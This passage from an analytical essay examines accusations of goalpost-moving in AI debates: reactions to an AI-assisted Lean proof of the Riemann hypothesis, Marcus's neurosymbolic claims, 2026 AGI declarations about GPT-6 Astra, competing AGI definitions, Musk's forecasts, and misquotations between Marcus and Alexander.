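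Yudkowsky did not move the goalposts, since he named a sign and did not change what it meant after it appeared. But Sutherland spoke of an AI that can prove the hypothesis, and this proof also needed Alpöge. Anyone who counts it as meeting Sutherland's condition has relaxed that condition, much as Alexander did when he accepted robots in place of people in his bet on image generators. How much the difference matters depends on how much of the work Claude could have done alone.

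Snider accepts that, given the proof, powerful AI will probably come soon, but he thinks the proof is no reason to expect a worse outcome. He argues that models became superhuman researchers before they could act broadly in the world, which gives people a chance to use them for safety research. He also claims that Claude is trustworthy enough to work unsupervised for weeks. That claim is hard to reconcile with Marcus's account of constant human guidance, and Alpöge's announcement doesn't settle whose account is more accurate.

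### Whether a proof must give understanding

Other critics accept that the code is valid but deny that it does what a proof should do. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who follows a proof can see why the result is true without trusting anyone else. With millions of lines of Lean, people have to trust the checking software.

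De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many mathematicians regard formal proofs, the kind Lean checks, as the ideal. They suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal for mathematical proofs". Someone who had always treated a formal check as the highest standard, and rejected it as soon as AI met it, would have changed their criterion. But De Toffoli and Duede present the change openly, so they are not moving the goalposts in the strict sense.

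The demand for understanding resembles an objection philosophers raised in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. People who welcomed the Riemann proof share this concern. Persiflage's first reaction was "Amazing!", but he also tells his students that understanding is the goal. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

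A lack of understanding is therefore a good reason for mathematicians to keep working on the proof, but not to say that Claude achieved little. Whether people can follow an argument depends partly on how someone presents it, and the Lean code establishes that the hypothesis is true even if nobody can explain why.

The clearest accusation of goalpost-moving after the proof came from Häggström, a mathematical statistician. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) described a fellow researcher who said that AI is not creative because it has never independently come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström called this goalpost-moving and wrote that goalpost-moving had never been so "intense and frantic".

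Häggström does not report that the researcher had ever accepted solving such a problem as a test of creativity, so this may not be goalpost-moving in the strict sense. His other objection is stronger. A mathematical question takes many years to become famous, and the best models have been able to do independent research for less than one year, so no AI could have met the researcher's standard yet, however creative it was.

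### Whether Marcus claims credit after the fact

Marcus's opponents also accuse him of waiting for a system to succeed, finding something symbolic in it and counting the success as a victory for neurosymbolic AI. Lean is symbolic in the relevant sense because it applies explicit rules to exact statements, and so is a code interpreter, which runs the code a model writes.

Marcus began arguing for such combinations long before these successes. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning* treated deep learning as one tool among many and argued that other techniques must supplement it if AI is to become general. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, he exempted models joined to symbolic systems from his pessimism. In July 2025, he claimed that models' better performance with a code interpreter had vindicated him.

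Marcus's most recent claim concerns GPT-6 Astra, which did very well in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments. The test's organizers reported that the model kept compact notes on each puzzle, recording the lengths of its parts and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called these notes symbolic world models and found them "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

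Whether these claims are fair depends on where the system uses symbolic methods. Developers can use a symbolic tool during training, for example by having Lean check a model's attempts and rewarding the successful ones. The finished model may work without Lean. A model can also call a tool while it answers, for example by writing a program and reading the result. Developers can also build symbolic parts into the model itself, such as explicit variables that work the same way whatever value they hold.

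| Where the symbols are | Did Marcus's earlier claims cover it? | What would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used in training | Only in the broad sense that deep learning needs help from other techniques | A model that reasons reliably although its developers used no symbolic checker or solver to train it |
| Tools called while answering | Yes, through the same broad claim and the 2022 exception | A model that is just as reliable with its tools switched off |
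| Parts built into the model | Yes, this was the main target of his 2018 criticisms | A reliable model with no such parts |

Most of the detailed criticisms in the 2018 paper are about the network itself. Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21, and pointed out that people can use it correctly as soon as they hear the definition. He thought they could do this because they represent relationships between "algebra-like variables", and wrote that deep learning had no way to learn abstractions from definitions. He also argued that networks had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as one clause inside another.

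The Riemann proof is some evidence against these criticisms. Lean code consists of definitions, variables and deeply nested structures, and Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. If Claude wrote millions of lines of it without built-in symbolic parts, then a network can learn to handle such structures well. Marcus had worded his criticisms cautiously, however, describing the limits of deep learning "thus far". Lean's error messages may also have helped Claude correct many failed attempts, so the finished code does not show how reliably Claude writes Lean on the first attempt.

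Another passage in the 2018 paper partly explains AI's success in mathematics. Marcus wrote that with infinite data and computing power, "there might be little need for any other technique." Real data are limited, but a model can keep attempting proofs while Lean identifies the valid ones, which gives developers an almost endless supply of reliable examples. On this view, deep learning should do best in mathematics. But the explanation helps both sides, because Lean, a symbolic tool, supplies the data and deep learning does everything else.

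The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept are hard to classify in the table. If the model learned to write them during ordinary training, nobody built symbolic parts into it. That would support both Marcus's view that explicit models of the world are useful and the boosters' view that networks can develop such models themselves. Marcus admitted in the same post that outsiders knew little about how the system works, so it was too early to call the result a vindication.

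The accusation that Marcus claims credit after the fact is therefore only partly fair. He had said deep learning would need help, and code interpreters are a form of help. But his general claim was so broad that almost any modern system fits it, and the more specific criticisms that could have distinguished his view have been less accurate.

Marcus also cites symbolic tools in support of different conclusions. In September he treated the symbols in GPT-6 Astra as vindication, while in November he treated the symbolic tools behind the Riemann proof as a reason to think that it would not generalize. These positions are compatible, since Lean is a specialized tool and he wants general models of the world. But he should classify models the same way when they fail. If a model with a code interpreter counts as neurosymbolic when it succeeds, it also counts as neurosymbolic when it invents a fact,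 so its mistakes are not evidence only against deep learning.

Marcus does not say in these posts what result would show that symbolic tools are unnecessary. Alexander's 2022 forecast that AGI would not require deliberately added neurosymbolic methods is similarly vague, because companies deliberately give their models code interpreters, though not necessarily because they agree with Marcus.

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a partial test. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with systems that included AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean. In 2025 OpenAI reported a gold-medal score from a model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language and could not use tools. OpenAI's result counts against the idea that a model must call symbolic tools to reason well about difficult mathematics. It does not show whether OpenAI used a symbolic checker in training,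 so Marcus could still credit one unless the company publishes how it trained the model.

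## Claims that AGI has arrived and the changing meaning of the term

Critics of deep learning also accuse its boosters of moving the goalposts, saying that they lower the standard for AGI or postpone its predicted date after failing to build it. Two announcements in September 2026 gave the critics new examples.

On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." Neither named a test that Astra had passed.

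Huang had a commercial interest. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That doesn't make his claim false. A bigger problem is that he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, and if he was right then, it did not arrive with Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that Huang made the March claim in response to the podcaster Lex Fridman's definition of AGI as AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two such declarations before September.

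Brockman was more cautious. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, as cited in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. With AGI defined this loosely, it is hard to think of a result that could prove his claim about the threshold wrong.

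### Astra and the tests researchers had proposed

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's time. The society, which has its own journal and conference, noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's most impressive result was on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar puzzle environments. Earlier leading models had scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra can learn new things within a session.

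Its other scores varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these tests has an agreed pass mark for AGI.

The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for two older tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something that its designers cannot explain through its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence. Another proposed test, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a model without a body cannot attempt.

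The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems, and Marcus and Brundage's bet has a similar rule. Days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it.

The organizers of ARC-AGI-3 wrote of Astra that they were "not claiming that it is AGI", as Information Age reported, and they caution that even a perfect score on the benchmark would not prove general intelligence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. A harder ARC test would therefore not be goalpost-moving, although having "AGI" in the test's name encourages people to treat passing it as achieving AGI.

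### Competing definitions

Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. In the 1990s, a small group of researchers working on AGI wanted to build machines with broad abilities and saw nothing special about the human level. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people now use the term for superhuman intelligence, or even for consciousness.

In 2023, Peter Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued that AGI already existed because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas later told Musser that a system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Two people can therefore agree on what Astra can do and still disagree about whether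 it is AGI, if one requires only breadth and the other also requires a high level of ability.

Companies have also defined AGI in terms of money. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. They cite a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because a narrow product could earn that much, while a general system could lose money if it were expensive to run. Fridman's criterion of a $1 billion company has the same weakness and sets a much lower threshold.

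The consultancy Forrester published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra now meets them.

| Who gave the definition | What counts as AGI | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Nobody has shown that it has |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement | A system that could make $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's payments no longer depend on AGI |
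| Marcus, 2022 | Flexible, general intelligence, at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's | No, according to Marcus |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | A model that can do things nobody directly trained it to do | Yes, in their view, by 2023 |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | Not yet, judging by his later forecasts |
| Forrester, 2025 | Software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools | Barely, according to Forrester |
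| Fridman, March 2026 | AI that could build a $1 billion company | Yes, according to Huang |

People who chose different definitions from the start have not moved the goalposts. To show that boosters moved them, critics need to find a person or company that set one standard for AGI and later used an easier one.

### Did OpenAI abandon its own standard?

Under the strict definition, boosters can also move the goalposts, by lowering the standard for AGI instead of raising it. A booster does this by saying that AGI must pass a certain test, then announcing that AGI has arrived although no system has passed it, without acknowledging the change.

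OpenAI's charter comes close to setting such a test. Astra would have to be highly autonomous and outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI did not show this at the launch. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the company had left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work, which would have been the most relevant evidence.

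Some news reports used a definition that is easier to meet. The Next Web (2026) wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and quoted Brockman as saying, "I think we're there." Its article on Huang attributed that definition to OpenAI's charter, which is worded differently. "Generally smarter" leaves out autonomy and work, so a model might qualify through exam results alone.

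Brockman's remarks come closer to goalpost-moving than anything else the boosters said that month. OpenAI's charter had defined AGI, nobody had shown that Astra met the definition, and he said he thought AGI was here. He admitted that the term was blurry, but he did not say he was setting that definition aside. In his defence, he was giving a personal opinion, and OpenAI's official launch posts did not mention AGI. The charter also does not explain how to measure "most economically valuable work", so it would be hard to prove that Astra falls short.

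Tech Trenches, a technology blog, points to the timing. Until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments under its deal with Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. Under the new terms the payments run through 2030 regardless, so that reason had gone by September. More likely, Brockman could use the word loosely because it no longer had legal consequences.

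He had not changed his forecast either. In April he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI". But he gave no test for AGI then, so his September remark cannot confirm the forecast.

### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra, that AGI already existed. Their case is much more detailed than Huang's or Brockman's.

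Chen and colleagues start from the assumption that people have general intelligence. They then reject requirements that people do not have to meet. An AI system does not need to be superintelligent, and many features of human thought are not essential. Instead of looking for one decisive test, they propose judging AI as we judge people, by collecting increasingly demanding evidence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels:

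- *Turing-test level:* basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- *Expert level:* gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- *Superhuman level:* revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models have reached the first two levels. They do not require the third, because few people ever reach it. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, they conclude that AI is generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

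The complaint that sceptical hypotheses "retreat before each new success" is fair when applied to Marcus's defence of his GPT-3 questions, but less fair when applied to his bet with Brundage, which has a stated pass mark.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, reply that the boosters have changed the standard. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with success on benchmarks. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments.

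That definition helps Quattrociocchi and colleagues less than they suggest. It makes intelligence a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI, so it cannot show that current models fall short. It also concerns only what an agent achieves, yet they go on to criticize definitions based on behaviour because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had not seen before, though nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason abstractly.

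Their evidence from language models has a similar problem. In one experiment, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a hidden difference in how the two make judgements. But overconfidence is a difference in behaviour that a better test could measure.

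The critics have a stronger case when they question what examinations show. An examination tells us a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly count the objects in a simple picture. Models' abilities do not go together in the same way, as the visual mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* show. Judging AI "as we judge people" can therefore lead us to overestimate how general it is. Chen and colleagues' levels also do not measure reliability directly.

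Parts of the reply are also out of date. It cites studies from 2023 to support its claim that AI can reliably do only a small part of most jobs. It describes AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mainly the rapid recombination of existing techniques, which is harder to say of Claude's part in the Riemann proof.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk's forecasts are the critics' favourite example of postponement.

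| When Musk made the forecast | What he forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | Missed |
| May 2022 | AGI by 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| May 2024 | AGI "next year" | Missed by his own definition |
| Late 2025 | AGI at his company xAI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026 | Open |
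| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | Open |

Musk has moved his predicted date both later and earlier. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, cites a New York Times interview for his 2020 forecast, which pointed to 2025. Fortune (2022) reported that he expected AGI by 2029. Two years later he brought the date forward, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*.

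Musk made the May 2024 forecast in a two-word reply to a Google employee, which Gizmodo (2025) reported alongside his newer date. A month before that exchange, Futurism had quoted him defining AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and expecting it within two years at most. He therefore cannot defend the forecast with Chen and colleagues' definition, under which he might have been right, since they thought AGI existed by February 2026.

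After Musk's August 2026 forecast, Marcus wrote that all Musk had done was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027". The date did move by two years, and Musk's post did not mention the missed deadline. His first deadline was almost 21 months away in April 2024, and the new one was 16 months away in August 2026.

The wording also changed. The new version excludes physical work but requires AI to be superhuman at everything people do on computers, so the forecast did not become easier to meet. Musk has not declared success by a lower standard, so this is not goalpost-moving in the strict sense. He replaced failed forecasts without admitting that they had failed, whereas Barnett openly conceded his bet.

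Musk also seems to disagree with Huang and Brockman about Astra. In mid-September, he said that xAI's future Grok 4.9 might match Astra, according to *马斯克放话* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that AGI would be Grok 5. If Grok 4.9 could match Astra and still not be AGI, then Astra is not AGI either. Critics who treat boosters as one group with a shifting standard overlook such disagreements.

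### Have critics refused to admit that AI passed the old bar?

Boosters answer that the old standard was lower than critics now pretend. The writer Robin Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, dates AGI to the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, because that single model did better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained for each one. He imagines showing the GPT-3 researchers the models of 2026 and asking for their verdict.

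The OpenAI researchers in Sloan's thought experiment would surely have been astonished, but their astonishment is not a criterion for AGI. OpenAI's charter, which predates the paper, already set a more demanding standard than doing many language tasks. The thought experiment is also about researchers at OpenAI, whereas the goalpost-moving accusation is about critics. Marcus had dismissed the Turing test as a test of gullibility in 2014, years before language models could pass it, so he did not abandon that standard when they did.

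Some early AGI researchers also do not accept that AGI has arrived. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text than current models need. This resembles Pinker's comparison with children, and it concerns how a system learns as well as what it can do. Ben Goertzel said that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His complaint partly supports the boosters' case, because if Astra can do what an experienced researcher does, it has reached a human level on those tasks. Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point".

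Forrester's analysts make the most direct accusation against Marcus. They say he helped develop a definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI. But Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, about ten months before the definition appeared.

But Forrester's analysts are right about how demanding the tasks are, and Marcus cited the list in his response to Huang. He and Brundage had agreed on what eight successes would show, but not that a system with fewer lacks generality. If Marcus uses the list to argue that Astra is not AGI, he turns a sufficient condition into a necessary one. His 2022 definition gives him a better argument because it requires human-level reliability.

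Forrester's own standard is very lenient. It defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains, but its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. Its analysts found Astra just over the threshold on two of their three criteria and called collaboration "the thin leg". They say they have not moved the goalposts, because they wrote these criteria down in advance. They also say this stage came a year earlier than anybody had thought possible, although they had forecast it for between 2026 and 2030.

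Critics have also accused the industry of avoiding the term. Before Astra, Gizmodo reported that AI companies were moving away from "AGI" and suggested this was because language models could not achieve it. If critics treat avoiding the term as a sign of failure and using it as a sign of lower standards, boosters will be criticized either way. Huang and Brockman did not publish a test in advance, but boosters could answer both charges by publishing one before the next model comes out.

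## What each side says the other claimed, checked against the originals

Forrester's analysts got the order of events wrong when they accused Marcus of shifting the debate. Mistakes like this are common, because each side often argues against a summary of what the other wrote. The table compares six summaries with the original wording.

Four of the six attributed claims come from exchanges between Alexander and Marcus. The fifth comes from *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a December 2024 Platformer article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. The sixth is a slogan that Marcus attributed to boosters in slides for a 2023 talk. The best original to compare it with is Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern later judged Alexander's picture bet.

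| Who described whom | The summary | The original |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander on Marcus, 2025 | Marcus "declared that scaling had failed" | "So far it has failed", about John Locke's theory of learning |
| Alexander on Marcus, 2022 | "Marcus' bet that GPT-4 will be perfect" | An offer to find "lots of examples of failures" within a day |
| Platformer on Marcus, 2024 | Superintelligence is unlikely "any time soon, if ever" | "AGI will come, just not soon" |
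| Marcus on Alexander, 2022 | If models keep improving, "AGI will be here soon enough" | "Close to 50-50" on whether scaling leads to an understanding of the world |
| Marcus on Alexander, 2025 | "Therefore AI has mastered compositionality" | On a hard prompt, GPT-4o "still can't get it quite right" |
| Marcus on boosters, 2023 | "Scale is all you need" | GPT is "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI |

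### Alexander's versions of Marcus

In his essay on GPT-2 in The Gradient, Marcus wrote that Locke's theory had failed "so far" and that empiricism had not worked "thus far". In the same sentence where he suggested investing in other approaches, he called GPT-2 "a triumph for empiricism". Alexander's summary omits the time qualifiers and describes Marcus as saying that scaling had failed, which he did not say in the essay.

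The change of subject is partly defensible, because a reader could fairly take Marcus's essay as a verdict on scaling as of January 2020. He began it with a quotation from OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He ended by arguing that huge amounts of compute and data had produced only superficial and unreliable knowledge.

Omitting "so far" distorts Marcus's claim more. Alexander used the essay as an example of people claiming that AI can "never" do something without real understanding, but Marcus had written about what GPT-2 could not do and where researchers should invest next.

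Alexander quoted the whole original passage in June 2022. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that Marcus had concluded that "nothing like this will ever be able to imitate the brain". When he described the usual cycle in *My Bet*, he also wrote that critics argue pattern-matchers "will never complete" certain tasks. Marcus has since given scaling more credit, writing in March 2024 that it had "undeniably helped", though he thought the basic problems remained.

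Alexander's remark about a "perfect" GPT-4 is a smaller distortion. Taken literally, it puts Marcus on the wrong side of his bet, since he was betting on failures. But Alexander had quoted the full offer near the start of the post and agreed that Marcus and Davis would find many problems. He was also joking, as he added "as if anything ever is!" The exaggeration is based on a reasonable point, because only a nearly perfect model could have beaten Marcus, but it could still mislead someone who read only the end of the post.

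### "Never", "not soon" and "not this way"

Newton wrote that he had come to associate Marcus with the views that superintelligence might never arrive and that LLMs would soon go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed. Marcus replied that he held neither view. He had emailed Newton the day before to say that "we will get to AGI", though only with new ideas, and he expected LLMs to survive as one tool among many.

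Newton's Platformer article contradicts itself on the first point, because it later correctly reports that Marcus believes powerful AI will arrive but doubts that generative AI will deliver it. Newton had more of an excuse on the second point, since he could quote Marcus saying that AI "will soon flame out".

Marcus's earlier writing supports his denial. His five predictions for Musk, as printed in The Next Web (2022), start with "In 2029, AI will not be able to". The list he published in April 2024 covered only the period up to the end of 2025. His Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) includes the line "For the first time in 40 years, I finally feel some optimism about AI."

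But people who remember Marcus saying "never" are right. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said the toxicity problem in models like GPT-3, their tendency to produce abusive language, "is never going to be solved". By March 2024 he reported some progress and said toxic language had become less common in ordinary use. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argued that LLMs would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, but that AGI could.

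His opponents often run three claims together:

- Current AI systems cannot do a certain task.
- LLMs will not be able to do it on their own, however large they become.
- No machine will ever do it.

Marcus often makes the first claim, has made versions of the second, and rejects the third. When he tells his critics that AGI will come, he corrects a misreading but does not defend the second claim, the one Alexander disputed.

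Many of the arguments about the first claim are not real disagreements, because "AI cannot do this now" and "AI will do this soon" can both be true. Marcus could be right that DALL-E 2 mixed up coloured blocks even if Alexander was right that a later model would not. Alexander recognised this in 2022, when he explained that his main point had been that the next update would fix some minor problems with DALL-E, and that he doubted Marcus wanted to dispute it. He objected to Marcus's confidence that language models would still be bad at reasoning "tomorrow".

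Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. Many people in AI safety believe that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, become far more capable than people and quickly transform the world. Williams defends "responsible AI scepticism", his term for doubt about how fast and how far this will go. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and do not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce.

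Williams does not think the sceptics have a decisive argument, so they must accept that the people he affectionately calls crazy may be right. He cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. The forecasters could have made this mistake about the speed of AI progress and still have been right about its direction.

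Marcus's view that AGI will come, "just not soon", fits this kind of scepticism. But his main argument is about method. A person can expect AGI, even fairly soon, and still believe that LLMs alone will not produce it. Asking only about direction, speed and scale leaves out the disagreement about method.

### Marcus's versions of Alexander

In his 2022 summary of Alexander's argument, Marcus included the claim that AGI would arrive "soon enough." He supported it with a quotation that is about image generation and does not mention AGI. In it, Alexander guessed that OpenAI would release a larger DALL-E within a year or two and that this model would solve the problems he had found.

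Marcus was right that Alexander took scaling seriously as a route to AGI, but Marcus added a timetable. The three AGI forecasts in Alexander's reply had no dates. Alexander also gave his "close to 50-50" estimate in that reply, so Marcus could not have taken it into account.

Marcus preserved some of Alexander's caution. His summary includes the condition "if they keep getting better", and he told readers that Alexander had carefully avoided claiming to have proved Marcus wrong.

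Marcus's 2025 account of Alexander's post on image generators becomes less careful as it goes on. He first wrote that Alexander had "more or less" argued that the problem was solved, and was "implying" that AI had mastered compositionality. Near the end, he set out Alexander's supposed reasoning in four steps, the last of which states as fact that AI has mastered compositionality, though Alexander wrote no such sentence.

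Marcus also changed a verb when quoting Alexander, who had opened by saying he bet that AI "would master image compositionality". Marcus wrote "master[ed]", using square brackets to mark the change, but readers can't tell from this that Alexander was describing a bet.

Marcus still had good reason to read the post as he did. If someone bets that AI will master a skill and then says he has won, readers will naturally conclude that AI has mastered it. In one heading, Alexander also announced the end of "Your Last Set Of Goalposts". But the post closes with the failed picture of a fox, so Marcus's charge is fair to the opening but not to the post as a whole.

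### Did boosters promise AGI from scaling alone?

The slogan "Scale is all you need" could mean that researchers already have the basic ingredients of intelligence and mostly need to use them on a much larger scale. It could also mean what Marcus calls "pure scaling", which is adding data and computing power to existing kinds of LLM.

Gwern's essay supports the first meaning. Under his *strong scaling hypothesis*, once researchers find a type of network that works well at any size, they can simply train larger versions. More sophisticated behaviour will "emerge naturally" because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its tasks and data. On this view, the benefits of scale are "the secret of AGI".

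For language models, the argument starts with the errors they make when predicting text. Gwern measures these errors in bits per character, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| What the model has learned | Approximate error in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often each letter and space occurs | 5 |
| Words, spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
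| Enough about how words go together for sentences to start making sense | 2 |
| As much as a person | 0.7 |

Gwern argued that the last part of the gap between models and people at predicting text contains most of what we call intelligence. To close it, a model must avoid mistakes such as losing track of who in a story is alive, having ice cream melt in a freezer, or confusing what several scheming characters know about one another. Each of these mistakes is so rare that it hardly affects the average error, so a model learns to avoid them only after it has dealt with everything easier. Gwern concluded that a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand it.

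OpenAI researchers had found that the error falls in a regular way as computing power increases. Gwern used a version of their formula, in which *C* is the computation used in training:

error = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

The formula measures error per token instead of per character. It gives 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation, a reduction of about 28%. But it does not predict what a model with an error of 1.24 could do. Gwern asked what such models would learn and answered, "I don't know."

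Marcus's 2022 essay raises much the same problem. In it, he objected that OpenAI had measured how well models predict words rather than how well they understand them. He and Gwern therefore agreed about what the formula measured but disagreed about what better prediction would lead to.

Gwern called GPT-3's design obsolete and its training data poor, and he did not claim that scaling it up would be enough by itself. He imagined a successor that would also learn from video, photographs and robotics, as part of a system that planned and practised thousands of tasks. He also gave reasons for doubt, such as that the world might not contain enough text or that abstract thought might need "an entirely different architecture", but he thought GPT-3's results had largely answered these doubts.

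He also wrote that the hypothesis was unpopular in the field and that Google's AI laboratories did not believe in it the way Sutskever and others at OpenAI did. He said DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of the mind before they can scale that part.

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus recalled that when he warned of diminishing returns in 2022, "everybody" dismissed him and said they would "just get more data". His account looks too simple. GPT-3 had changed some minds by then, but in June 2022 Alexander gave only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another major change of approach, so he thought pure scaling would probably not be enough.

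The laboratories' early statements were also vaguer than a promise of AGI. Sutskever said GPT-2 would do "amazing things" with enough data and computing power. OpenAI's scaling-laws paper, as quoted in Fortune (2025), described a "power-law" relationship between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power.

Marcus's 2022 essay quotes a bolder claim by Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, that deep learning would "be able to do everything". Marcus left out that Hinton said in the same interview, with MIT Technology Review, that this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs. The omission changes the meaning, because Hinton was not saying that scale alone would be enough.

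Marcus's evidence about Sam Altman is mostly indirect. He wrote that Altman "acted for a while like scaling was going to get him there", which is an inference from Altman's behaviour. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2024 that scaling laws were empirical observations, not physical laws. The blog post *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* says Marcus treated this as a sign that the industry was coming to agree with him. But Nadella's statement would show a change of mind only if he had previously said otherwise.

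The clearest statement from a laboratory came much later, in April 2026, when OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that text models were going to reach AGI. Marcus's slogan is therefore a fair summary of what Gwern and some people at OpenAI believed about the source of intelligence, but not of what boosters in general promised.

### How the claims get distorted

When restating the other side's claims, writers repeatedly drop hedges and time limits, turn "not yet" into "never", and treat one person's opinion as the view of a whole camp.

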